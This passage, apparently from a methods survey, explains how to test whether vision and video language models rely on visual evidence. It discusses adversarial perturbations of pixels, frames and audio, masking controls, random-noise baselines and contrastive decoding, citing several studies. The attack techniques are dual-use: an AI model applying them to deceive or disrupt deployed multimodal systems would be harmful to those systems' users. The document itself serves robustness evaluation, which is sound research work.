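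In one example, the attack made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly when asked about the same video. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it answered the fluids question from stored knowledge. The benchmark scores loosely fit this explanation, since the five open models' scores fell by an average of 0.07 on common-sense questions, compared with 0.15 on all questions. A run with a blank video would have tested the explanation directly, because a model relying on stored knowledge should answer equally well without the footage.

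### Separate masks for where and when

A tester can give every sampled frame the same pixel budget, restrict the edit to a few frames, or use separate masks for where and when the evidence appears. Equal budgets are best for finding the largest rise in the loss, because under a per-pixel limit, leaving one frame untouched doesn't allow larger edits to the others. Restricting the edit to $k$ frames can only weaken the attack, but raising $k$ from 1 shows how many frames must be edited to change the answer.

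*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) developed the third approach for classifiers that name an action in a short clip. In its example, a classifier could arrive at "put-down plate" by recognising the plate and guessing the action, or by recognising the downward movement and guessing the object. A single mask over pixels and frames can't show which it did.

Their appearance mask $M_a$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, and their motion mask has one value $m_t$ for each frame. The method first uses $M_a$ to blend each frame with a heavily blurred copy, much as a learned mask does for a single image. It then replaces every frame whose $m_t$ is 0.5 or less with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps. Choosing the nearest frame has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a weighted average. Over 500 steps, it looks for small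 masks that preserve the classifier's original noun and verb:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_{\mathrm{noun}}-\ln p_{\mathrm{verb}}+\lambda_A L_{\mathrm{area}}^{a}+\lambda_M L_{\mathrm{area}}^{m}+\lambda_S L_{\mathrm{smooth}}+\lambda_D L_{\mathrm{sep}}.$$

The area terms penalise a mask only for exceeding its budget. For the earlier five-pixel mask with sorted values (0, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 1), only the 0.2 is above its target, so the penalty falls from 0.13 to 0.04 before averaging, and the mask is free to shrink. The separation term stops the appearance mask from highlighting pixels in frames that the classifier never receives:

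$$L_{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{1}{THW}\sum_{t,h,w} M_{a,t,h,w}\,(1-m_t).$$

Freezing has clear advantages over the other ways to remove motion. Black frames are rare in ordinary footage and add an abrupt change at each end of the gap. Shuffled frames are real pictures, but they create movements that never happened, so the banana might seem to move in and out of the bowl. Averaged frames contain double images. A frozen frame is a real picture from the clip, and ordinary videos often contain still stretches.

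Vasu and colleagues argue for freezing mainly with this kind of argument. In one experiment, they replaced blended frames with frozen ones and got mixed results. With frozen frames, deleting the highlighted regions lowered the classifier's confidence more (a score of 0.16 instead of 0.21, where lower is better), but deleting the highlighted frames lowered it slightly less (0.10 instead of 0.08).

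They also state that freezing reduces motion to exactly zero, but this is true only if a single frame remains. For a clip of someone pouring water, their mask kept frames 3 and 6 of eight (numbered from 0), so the classifier received frame 3 five times and then frame 6 three times. A jump between two frames can still show direction, for example if a banana is above a bowl in the first and inside it in the second. Freezing also removes anything that appears only in the replaced frames, so a tester should check that the object in question is visible in the remaining frames.

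On cooking videos from EPIC-Kitchens-55, the masks for one classifier kept 10% of the pixels and 25% of the frames, and the classifier still predicted the original noun and verb in at least 97% of clips. The method did less well on Something-Something V2, whose action classes often differ only in direction. Keeping the chosen 22% of frames preserved the prediction in 13% of clips. The classifier for that dataset has no separate noun and verb outputs, so the method pushes the motion mask towards frames with a lot of movement. Even with separate outputs, the noun score influenced the motion mask about as strongly as the verb score did, so the two masks are not fully independent.

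The masks can expose a spurious cue. For the verb "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the classifier stayed about 90% confident. Perhaps a sink and wet hands are enough for the classifier to predict "wash". Vasu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test by editing the video.

These experiments used classifiers with eight-frame inputs. A multimodal model has no noun and verb outputs, but a tester could ask what the person is holding and what they are doing with it, and use the log-probabilities of the two answers instead. Running five hundred steps through a large language model would take far longer than the 12 seconds per clip that Vasu and colleagues report.

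### How much of the timeline to disturb

Reversing a clip keeps all the frames but changes their order, so it tests whether a model uses that order. If the original clip shows a banana going into a bowl, the correct answer for the reversed clip is that the banana comes out. A model that answers "in" both times isn't using the order.

Smaller temporal edits may be more informative. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEAR*, used them to reduce hallucinations, meaning statements that the video doesn't support. When the model is uncertain about its next word, STEAR finds the 10% of visual tokens that receive the most attention in the middle layers. It feeds those tokens back into the middle layers, and also makes a second version in which it shuffles or partly averages their content over time. It then compares the scores from the intact version, $o^+$, with those from the corrupted one, $o^-$:

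$$o = (1+\alpha)\,o^{+}-\alpha\,o^{-}, \qquad \alpha = 0.75.$$

Suppose "in" scores 5 with the intact tokens and 2 with the corrupted ones, while "out" scores 5.5 with both. The model's normal answer would be "out". The combined scores are 7.25 for "in" and 5.5 for "out", so the answer changes to "in", whose score depended on the order of events.

Fan and colleagues varied how much of the video they corrupted and measured the accuracy of LLaVA-Video-7B on two hallucination benchmarks:

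| Corrupted over time | EventHallusion | VidHalluc |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 47.4% | 41.0% |
| Selected patches | 54.8% | 44.1% |
| Random patches | 54.0% | 43.9% |
| Whole frames | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| Whole video | 50.1% | 42.5% |

Corrupting local parts of the video exposed unsupported answers better than corrupting all of it, judged by how much the correction improved accuracy. Fan and colleagues argue that global corruption makes the input more unnatural without testing the relevant evidence. But random patches did almost as well as selected ones, so keeping the corruption small seems to matter more than finding the right patches. STEAR also edits tokens after the encoder has processed the video, which isn't quite the same as editing the video itself.

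Changing the order or timing of frames can make a video model repeat itself endlessly, which a tester could mistake for an effect of lost evidence. *VideoSTF* (2026) reports this failure in tests of video models. With up to 30 attempts per video, edits caused it in 28% to 72% of cases for InternVL3.5-8B, depending on the kind of edit, all on videos that had originally produced normal output. Reversing the frames caused it least often. Testers should count repetitive outputs separately from wrong answers.

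### Perturbing only the sound

Some models also take a soundtrack, which gives the tester another channel to attack. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, left the picture and question alone and added a perturbation to the audio. They learned one ten-second perturbation for a whole dataset and repeated it through longer clips, so the attack is not adaptive. Most of their experiments used VideoLLaMA2 and AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They compared six losses and a combination of all six:

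| What the attack tries to do | Correct answers overturned on AVQA |
|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% |
| Increase attention to the audio | 56.2% |
| Randomise attention | 17.2% |
| Change the internal activations | 15.1% |
| All six together | 96.0% |

The figure for the correct-answer loss seems to be low because the search was unfinished. With more training examples and 500,000 steps instead of 300,000, the same loss overturned 93% of answers. The perturbations transferred poorly. The combined attack, trained on AVQA, overturned only 14% of correct answers on a set of questions about musical performances.

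The perturbation in Hussain and colleagues' encoder attack had about 1.5 times the energy of the original sound, and the one in their combined attack had about four times, according to their signal-to-noise figures. These figures seem inconsistent with their description of some of the effective attacks as having low perceptual distortion, which they based on a comparison of spectrograms. A perturbation this strong may drown out the evidence in the soundtrack, so it doesn't meet the usual requirement that the correct answer still be available.

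The combined attack reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, far below guessing. Lost sound can't explain this, because the model could still have used the picture or guessed. The perturbation must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. It also raised the measured attention to audio tokens from 9.0 to 29.2. The model's average confidence on the overturned answers was still 0.85, compared with 0.93 on clean audio.

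An attack on one channel can therefore show that the channel can change the answer, but not that the model relied on it beforehand. Suppose an adversarial sound makes a model call the green banana yellow. The original soundtrack was never evidence for "green", because colour is not audible. Ranking channels by how easily an attack succeeds doesn't make sense either, because a budget of 0.3 on a sound wave and one of 8/255 on a pixel have no common unit.

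Removing each channel in turn is a better test of reliance. These invented probabilities of the correct answer show three patterns a tester might find:

| What the model needs | Picture and sound | Picture only | Sound only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

An adversarial soundtrack could change the answer in all three cases. The test needs a run with both channels removed, because otherwise a tester could mistake a strong language prior for two redundant sources of evidence. Silence and black frames can also be unnatural inputs, so the test is worth repeating with a soundtrack or picture from an unrelated clip.

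## Comparing with random noise, random masks and dropped frames

A model that answers "yellow" when PGD perturbs a picture of the green banana might also answer "yellow" when the picture is grainy. To find out how much of the damage comes from optimising the perturbation, the tester repeats the run with a random change of the same size. Tests with random noise measure how well the model tolerates poor image quality, while tests with random masks and dropped frames measure how much of the input is redundant. Tests with optimised changes measure the worst damage the search can find within the size limit.

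### Why noise of the same size does so little

FGSM makes every term of the linear approximation $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$ positive, which raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Now let a coin flip decide whether each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, so that $\delta_i=\varepsilon s_i$ with $s_i$ equal to 1 or −1. Each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average change in the loss is zero. The flips are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

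$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\varepsilon s_i\Big)=\varepsilon^2\sum_i g_i^2.$$

The typical change is the square root of this, which is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The ratio of the attack's effect to the typical effect of noise is therefore

$$R=\frac{\sum_i|g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}.$$

If all $n$ entries have the same size $c$, then $R=nc/(c\sqrt n)=\sqrt n$, its maximum. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the maximum is about 388. For 24 video frames of the same size, it is about 1,900. Real gradients are less even, so their ratios are lower. For the single image, the ratio is about 310 if the entries follow a bell curve centred on zero, and about 39 if 1% of the entries are equal in size and the rest are zero.

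Even the worst of many random perturbations usually raises the loss far less than FGSM does. In the earlier example with invented gradients, FGSM raised the loss by 1.18, while random changes typically moved it by 0.003. The worst of 1,000 random draws would usually raise it by about 0.01.

The approximation breaks down for strong noise. If $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to value $i$, curvature adds an average change of about

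$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\sum_i H_{ii}.$$

This term doesn't cancel, and it grows with the square of the noise. It is 900 times as large for noise of 60/255 as for noise of 2/255, although even a second-order approximation is doubtful for noise that large. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 65 (on a scale of 0 to 255) also brightens a black pixel by 26 on average, because clipping stops the pixel from getting any darker. Heavy noise therefore reduces a picture's contrast as well as making it grainy. The ratio of 388 describes tiny changes to the loss and can't be used to predict how far accuracy will fall.

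### Noise and optimised changes at equal budgets

The cleanest comparison comes from work on video captions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Your Video Content*, wanted to stop video models from captioning people's personal videos. They perturbed clips of eight frames and measured how similar each model's caption was to the dataset's own caption, using CLIP. For Video-LLaMA on 100 clips from one dataset, the similarity was 0.788 without any perturbation. With random or optimised changes, it was:

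| Perturbation | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| PGD, raising the loss on the clean caption | 0.704 | 0.682 | 0.650 | 0.609 |
| PGD, changing the model's features | 0.677 | 0.641 | 0.606 | 0.583 |

Optimised changes of 2/255 clearly made the captions worse, while random noise with eight times the budget had no harmful effect. The result held for three models and three datasets at 16/255. Noise never moved caption similarity by more than about 0.012, while the optimised changes lowered it by 0.07 to 0.20. The scores don't measure what share of the captions' content was lost, because even unrelated captions have some similarity. Comparing each caption with those of other videos would provide a baseline.

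Random noise is an even clearer control when the attack aims for a rare outcome. Liu, Gao and colleagues also optimised perturbations to make Video-LLaMA return an empty caption. This worked on none of the clips at 2/255, 10% at 4/255, 79% at 8/255 and all of them at 16/255. Random noise produced no empty captions at any of these budgets.

### Strong noise against PGD on video questions

*Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared much stronger noise with PGD. It used *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about a thousand multiple-choice questions on first-person videos, which cover the camera wearer's goals, beliefs or next actions. Goal questions have three options and the others have four, so guessing gives 33% or 25% accuracy. The text alone helps little, because Li, Veerabadran and colleagues removed questions that two language models could reliably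 answer without the video.

The model was LLaVA-Next-Video, a 7-billion-parameter model that received 24 frames per clip. Its accuracy was:

| Input | Goals | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Clean video | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.0% | 35.3% | 25.1% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 29.1% | 22.2% | 16.4% |

Noise removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing on go questions about goals and about a quarter on questions about beliefs, so very poor image quality clearly hurts its performance. On questions about actions, the model scored no better than chance even with the clean video. Its 1.1-point rise under noise amounts to three or four questions, which is too small to be meaningful.

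Accuracy on actions fell to 16.4% under PGD, well below guessing, even though the model had no useful evidence about actions to lose. PGD must have pushed it away from the correct option. The same effect probably accounts for some of the drop on goals and beliefs, so a tester can't treat the whole 32-point drop on goals as a measure of how much the model relied on the video.

The noise had a standard deviation of 50 to 80 on the 0-to-255 scale, while PGD could change a value by at most 16, so the typical change from noise before clipping was at least three to five times as large. The gap may be wider, because Liu, Li and colleagues applied the limit of 16/255 to the "normalized" video. If that means they had already divided the pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.27, PGD could change ordinary pixel values by only about 4/255.

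This mismatch strengthens the conclusion that optimisation matters, since the smaller change did more damage. But the experiment doesn't show how much damage random noise as small as the PGD perturbation would do. The caption results suggest it would do very little, though they come from other models and a different task.

### Using noise to bring out the language prior

Random noise is better than an optimised perturbation for finding out what a model would output if it could get little information from the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used it this way in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. As they add noise to a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" falls and the usual colours, such as "yellow", become more likely.

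Their method scores every possible next word twice, once with the clean image and once with a noisy copy. It then combines the two scores with the formula STEAR later used for shuffled video tokens.

Suppose that for the green banana, "yellow" scores 4.5 with the clean image and 4.0 with the noisy one, while "green" scores 4.0 and 1.0. The model would normally answer "yellow". If the formula's weight $\alpha$ is 1, each combined score is twice the clean score minus the noisy one, which gives 5.0 for "yellow" and 7.0 for "green". An absurd word could also win if its score with the noisy image were very low, so the method considers only words that were reasonably likely with the clean image.

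PGD would spoil this subtraction because the resulting scores would reflect the attack as well as the prior. It lowers the probability of the correct answer in any way that works, which may mean raising the probability of "purple" or "metal". Random noise isn't chosen to favour a particular wrong answer, so the scores it produces mostly reflect the prior.

Unlike a blank image, a noisy one can still show the banana's outline after the noise has hidden the colour of the peel, and the outline is a spurious cue for "yellow". If the model gives "yellow" a much higher probability with the noisy image than with a blank one, it is probably using the shape as well as the words of the question.

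Liu, Li and colleagues used a similar contrast to steer LLaVA-Next-Video, but replaced the noisy copies with PGD ones. They recorded the output of every attention head for clean and perturbed videos and averaged the differences. While the model answered new questions, they added this visual vector to the heads that best told the two kinds of video apart. They made a second vector by contrasting correct and incorrect answers to questions about the same video. Accuracy with each version was:

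| Steering | Goals | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| Random vector | 62.1% | 39.2% | 25.4% |
| Visual vector from PGD | 73.2% | 39.2% | 25.3% |
| Answer vector | 72.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| Both, with PGD videos | 74.5% | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| With noisy videos | 70.4% | 39.2% | 24.9% |

They compare the last two rows and conclude that PGD gives a more accurate direction than noise. This is hard to accept without knowing what the last row contains. If it includes the answer vector, as the method's formula implies, adding a visual vector made from noise lowered accuracy by two to six points compared with the answer vector alone. If it doesn't, the fair comparison is with the visual vector from PGD alone, which is ahead by only 2.8 points on goals and by almost nothing on the rest.

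On questions about goals, the visual vector from PGD scored 11 points higher than the random control vector, so it must contain something relevant to those questions. On questions about beliefs and actions, it did no better than the control.

### Noise, blur and compression across many models

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, tested fourteen video models under a wider range of conditions. They used 9,800 questions, some about what a video shows and others requiring world knowledge as well. For each condition, they reported the share of a model's originally correct answers that stayed correct. The averages over the fourteen models were:

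| Condition | Video content | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty subtitles | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Compression | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Motion blur | 77.5% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Misleading captions | 70.3% | 62.8% |

On questions about video content, the adversarial noise did no more damage than motion blur. Gaussian noise overturned more answers than the adversarial noise did for four of the models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. But Yang and colleagues had computed the adversarial noise on the vision encoders of three models, two of them among the fourteen tested, and transferred it to the rest. They did not adapt it to each model, so these figures are weak evidence about the worst case for any of the fourteen. PGD run directly on a model whose weights are available would probably do much more damage.

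Yang and colleagues conclude that misleading evidence harms models more than poor image quality does. That is clearly true of the misleading captions. The averages for each group of three conditions also support the conclusion on world-knowledge questions, but on questions about video content the two groups are almost level, at 80.9% and 80.3%. The compression results also seem to contain an error, since they are identical to three decimal places on both sets of questions for all fourteen models.

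A more general problem is that some of the original answers were lucky guesses. PLLaVA-13B answered 45.8% of the video-content questions correctly. Suppose every question had four options, and the model knew some answers and guessed the rest. It would then have known about 28% of the answers and guessed another 18% correctly. If a perturbation only made it guess again on the questions it didn't know, three-quarters of those lucky guesses would become wrong, and about 70% of its correct answers would survive. Under motion blur, 69.9% did. A stronger model has fewer lucky guesses to lose, so it would look more robust even if blur hid no evidence from either model.

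A tester can correct for this by running another control that is too weak to hide anything, such as random changes of 1/255. Answers that change under it were already unstable, and the tester can subtract their rate from the rates of change in the other tests.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether people could still answer the questions, which is good practice for any of these controls. Three annotators looked at 200 perturbed clips for each condition. In every condition except misleading captions, at least 98.5% of the questions were still answerable, and the correct answer was unchanged in at least 99.5% of those.

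### Noise against missing patches

Masking image patches often lowers a model's accuracy far more than adding noise does. In *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.9% on mathematical and scientific benchmarks with clean images, 42.7% with noisy images and 27.5% when a random mask covered some patches. On medical images, the figures were 59.5%, 59.2% and 38.6%. The 3-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

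Gao, Wang and colleagues infer that models handle noise and masking by fundamentally different mechanisms. That inference is too strong, because they don't report the noise level or mask size for this comparison, and any model will tolerate faint noise better than a large mask. The strong noise that Liu, Li and colleagues used lowered LLaVA-Next-Video's score on goals by 14.5 points, so tolerance of noise has limits. Running each edit at several strengths would show whether the difference is due only to the strengths used.

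Results on individual benchmarks are more informative, since both edits presumably had similar strengths throughout. Masking reduced the 7B model's accuracy from 33.8% to 8.0% on Geometry3K, whose problems depend on diagrams, but only from 43.7% to 39.6% on MMK12, a set of school problems. One MMK12 question asks which statement about making ammonia is incorrect, and a chemistry student could answer it without a picture. The small drop on MMK12 may therefore reflect questions that don't need the image. Running the benchmark with blank images would test this.

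### Random masks against guided ones

A guided mask may change an answer because it hides the evidence or just because it hides so much of the picture. Comparing it with a random mask of the same area helps to separate the two causes. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made its guided masks with Grad-ECLIP, a method that uses CLIP's gradients to find the patches most relevant to a caption. The researchers measured the share of content words that a model's captions had in common before and after masking. At every mask size, guided masks lowered this share more than random masks did.

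This result is good evidence that the guided patches carried more of what the captions described. But Grad-ECLIP chose them using CLIP, so they aren't necessarily the patches that the captioning model relied on most. Zhang, Bai and colleagues measured how well two maps agreed by taking the top 20% of patches from each and dividing the number they share by the number in either. LLaVA's own map had an overlap of 0.22 with Grad-ECLIP's, but only 0.11 with ordinary maps from two CLIP encoders.

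These numbers also need a random baseline. If each map marks a share $k$ of the patches at random, the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{k^2}{2k-k^2}=\frac{k}{2-k},$$

which is 0.11 for $k=0.2$. The ordinary CLIP maps therefore agreed with LLaVA's no better than chance, and Grad-ECLIP's agreed about twice as well as chance. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also looked at an earlier attack on vision encoders, VT-Attack. The patches whose features it changed most had an overlap of 0.13 with the patches that Grad-ECLIP marked, so an unguided attack can be effective while doing its damage almost anywhere in the picture.

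A random mask that leaves the answer unchanged shows very little about grounding. If the banana covers 20 of 196 patches and a random mask hides 98, the mask hides ten of the banana's patches on average and nearly always leaves between six and fourteen visible. The chance that it hides all 20 is about one in three million. Any one of the visible patches may be enough to show that the banana is green.

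### Dropping frames

The same reasoning applies to video. Suppose a model receives 16 frames, four of them show the evidence, and any one of the four is enough. If the tester drops eight frames at random, the probability of losing all four is

$$\binom{12}{4}\Big/\binom{16}{8}=\frac{495}{12{,}870}\approx 0.04.$$

If half the frames are dropped at random and several frames show the evidence, even a perfectly grounded model would give the same answer about 96% of the time. If only one frame shows the evidence, the probability of losing it is 50%. Steady accuracy after dropping frames therefore suggests that the evidence appears in more than one frame. It can't distinguish a grounded model from one that ignores the video, but a test with a blank video can.

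The amount of redundancy depends on the questions and the model. Yang and colleagues gave models between 2 and 32 evenly spaced frames from each of 500 videos and found that 16 frames already provided most of the gain in accuracy. On EgoToM, some models needed far fewer. VideoLLaMA2-72B answered 46% of the belief questions correctly with eight frames spread over the whole clip, and 54% with only the last frame. The eight frames included the last one, so the other seven seem to have distracted the model, though part of the difference may be chance. On questions about goals, however, the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 79% with eight frames to 52% with only the last frame.

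### Matching the control to the attack

For pixel changes, random noise should match the PGD perturbation in typical size as well as in its limit $\varepsilon$. PGD pushes many values all the way to $\varepsilon$, whereas noise spread uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has a root-mean-square size of only $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$, or about 58% of the limit. Setting each value to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random is a fairer control. Randomly flipping the sign of each value in the finished PGD perturbation is a closer match still, because it preserves the size of the change at every pixel, apart from any clipping.

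Comparisons can also be misleading when perturbations are matched only by their average limit. The attack from Zhang, Bai and colleagues limits pixel changes to 8/255 on average, but allows larger changes where Grad-ECLIP finds relevant content. By their formula, if Grad-ECLIP's map evenly marked one-fifth of the image, the limit would be 33.6/255 there and 1.6/255 elsewhere. A perturbation that used its full limit everywhere would then have about three and a half times the energy of one that changed every pixel by 8/255. These larger changes may explain some of the attack's lead over VT-Attack (55.4% success on LLaVA, against 46.0%).

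Texture also affects the comparison, because independent noise partly averages out when the software shrinks an image, while an optimised pattern may not. Applying the PGD perturbation computed for a different image gives a control with a similar texture, although it may still have some adversarial effect.

The main matches are:

| Optimised change | Control | Keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD | The same changes with random signs | Size at each pixel, frames affected |
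| Guided mask | The same mask moved to a random place | Area, shape, fill |
| Selected frames | Random choice from the sampled frames | Number, spacing, replacement |

The table should include the mask's shape because scattered holes remove less information than a solid block of the same area. A randomly placed mask can still cover the evidence, so a test of grounding also needs a placebo edit designed to avoid it. For video, the control must hide frames that the model receives. If the guided edit hides four consecutive frames, the control should too, because hiding four scattered frames leaves neighbouring frames that show nearly the same scene.

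The effect of a random mask depends on where it lands, so one draw per question is too few. Twenty draws give a reasonable average. The tester should compare the guided result with that average, not with the most damaging draw, because picking the worst of many random masks is a crude form of optimisation.

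## Deciding whether a changed answer shows weak grounding

A tester covers the peel of the green banana with a black square, and the model changes its answer from "green" to "yellow". Squares of the same size elsewhere in the picture rarely have this effect. The changed answer does not by itself show weak grounding, because a model with perfect grounding would also stop answering "green" once the peel was hidden. The same change would suggest weak grounding if the tester had instead used a perturbation of 8/255 and left the peel plainly visible.

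To interpret the result, the tester needs to know whether the evidence survived the edit as well as what the model did:

| | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence removed | The answer did not need what the tester removed. Grounding is weak unless the evidence also appears elsewhere. | A grounded model would do this, but so would a model that any edit confuses. | The right response, provided the model still answers after an equal edit elsewhere. |
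| Evidence still plain to a person | The model either uses the evidence robustly or ignores the image. | The model is easy to fool. It may or may not have used the evidence before. | The perturbation has disrupted what the model sees, or made it too cautious. |

The most worrying result for grounding is when a model keeps its answer about the banana's color after the evidence is removed. Running the model on a blank image helps narrow down the cause. If it still says "green", the language prior is enough to explain the answer. If it doesn't, something else in the original picture must support "green". The model may still be well grounded if it used other evidence, such as the banana's reflection in the kettle, but not if it relied on a spurious cue, such as a kind of market stall where most of the bananas in the training pictures were green.

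If a model changes its answer to "yellow" when the peel is masked, its first answer depended on the evidence, as it should have. But the model arguably failed by then naming a colour it couldn't see, much as the model in the timetable example invented train times when the mask hid the real ones. Declining to answer would have been better. However, some models decline whenever they see a large black square, so a refusal counts in the model's favour only if it still answers when the square covers the tabletop instead.

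If the evidence is still plain and the model keeps its answer, the tester needs a blank-image run to interpret the result. If the answer changes, the model may still have detected the peel. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that five models could answer probing questions about the visual evidence correctly and still get the final question wrong. Even when they answered every probe correctly, their final accuracy was lower if the language prior was very strong. A tester can ask similar questions about the perturbed picture to find out whether the attack affected the model's perception or only its conclusion.

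The fairest way to check whether the evidence is "plain to a person" is to ask someone who has seen only the edited picture, because anyone who has seen the original already knows the colour.

### Removing evidence and planting false evidence

When the edit is a black square, it is easy to tell which of the table's two rows applies. An adversarial perturbation is harder to classify because it can weaken the signal from the peel, add a false signal for another colour, or do both.

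Suppose a model chooses between "green" and "yellow" by adding up points, with positive totals favouring "green". The question contributes −2, because most bananas are yellow, and the peel contributes +4. If the total is the difference between the two logits, the resulting +2 gives "green" a probability of 88%. Covering the peel leaves −2, so the model answers "yellow" with a probability of 88%. A perturbation that adds −4 without changing the peel's contribution also gives −2. The answer and confidence are the same in both cases, although the peel still contributes +4 in the second. Real models don't add up evidence this neatly, but the same ambiguity affects them.

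One way to tell the cases apart is to target an answer that neither the question nor the setting favours. Covering the banana's peel can't make "purple" likely, since bananas aren't usually purple. If a perturbation within the same budget makes the model answer "purple", it must have added a signal for that colour.

Some attacks add evidence that people can see. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that learned to insert local patches and textures instead of spreading faint noise over the whole picture. Such an edit can change the correct answer. If the attacker paints half of a fruit's peel yellow, a model that answers "yellow" when asked its color is arguably following the evidence.

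Faint perturbations often seem to remove evidence for the original answer and add evidence for another at the same time. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that a single perturbation can exploit this overlap to strengthen the target class while suppressing the original one. The demonstrations used small, controlled networks, but they are a good reason not to assume that an attack on "green" only removes evidence for green.

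Removal can also leave more behind than the tester intends. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) proposes isolating the language prior by masking only the regions that receive high attention in every layer and keeping most of the picture. It argues that larger edits are wasteful and destroy useful prior information. But the masked picture still contains the kitchen, the bowl and perhaps the banana's outline, so the new answer reflects those as well as the text. A blank image is a better way to measure the language prior, although a small mask is better for finding out what the model does without one piece of evidence.

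### Comparing attacked accuracy with the blank-image baseline

A common explanation for errors on degraded images is that the model falls back on its language prior. Leng and colleagues found support for this using random noise, which also made models more likely to report absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present, such as things usually found near a dining table. The blank-image baseline can test whether this also explains errors caused by an adversarial perturbation.

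Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with real images, 45% with blank images and 10% with perturbed ones. If the perturbation had only deprived the model of the image, accuracy should have fallen to about 45%. It fell 35 points further, so the attack must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. The model gets at least 35 of every 100 questions right with a blank image and wrong under attack. On those questions, the attacked answer differs from the one the model gives from its prior alone, so falling back on the prior can't explain the error.

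This doesn't rule out a fallback on other questions. The model gets at least 35 of the 100 questions right with the clean image and wrong with a blank one. For these, the tester can check whether the attack produces the same wrong answer as the blank image. With four options, a wrong answer picked at random would match a third of the time. A higher rate is weak support for a fallback, because lowering the probability of the correct answer tends to promote the model's second choice with the clean image, which may also be its blank-image answer. The informative questions are those where the two differ. If the second choice is "brown" and the blank-image answer is "yellow", a model that has fallen back on its prior should answer "yellow".

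Accuracy close to 45% under attack wouldn't prove a fallback either, since the model could be right about a different set of questions. Testing for a fallback requires comparing individual answers.

Published results show the same pattern as the invented ones. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a LLaVA model with the standard CLIP encoder answered 75.5% of a sample of VQA v2 questions correctly. Auto-PGD at 8/255 reduced this to 26.3%, and a stronger series of attacks reduced it to zero. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, a text-only model answered about 44% of VQA v2 questions correctly. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but LLaVA almost certainly did worse under attack than it would have with no picture. Accuracy under attack is therefore a bad estimate of how well a model can guess from text.

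Conversely, a correct answer under attack does not always show grounding. The model that still explained non-Newtonian fluids after CAVALRY-V perturbed the video may have drawn the answer from its training rather than from the video.

### Patterns that predict the answer but that people can't see

The push towards a wrong answer may come from real patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case for this view. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if that remains true after the worst perturbation within the budget:

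$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Suppose a perturbation can shift each of two features by up to 0.5. The first has an average $yf(x)$ of 1.0, so it falls to 0.5 at worst and still points to the correct class. The second has an average of only 0.2 and can fall to −0.3, which points to the wrong class, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two features, because either one lowers the loss.

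To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, until a standard classifier assigned each to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the pictures with the wrong classes and trained a new network on them. To a person, the training set looked entirely mislabelled, with dogs under "cat", for example. They tested the new network on normal pictures with correct labels:

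| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong class fixed for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. If every dog in the training set has the same wrong label, a network that learns what dogs look like will give real dogs that label. Yet the network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in normal pictures of the class.

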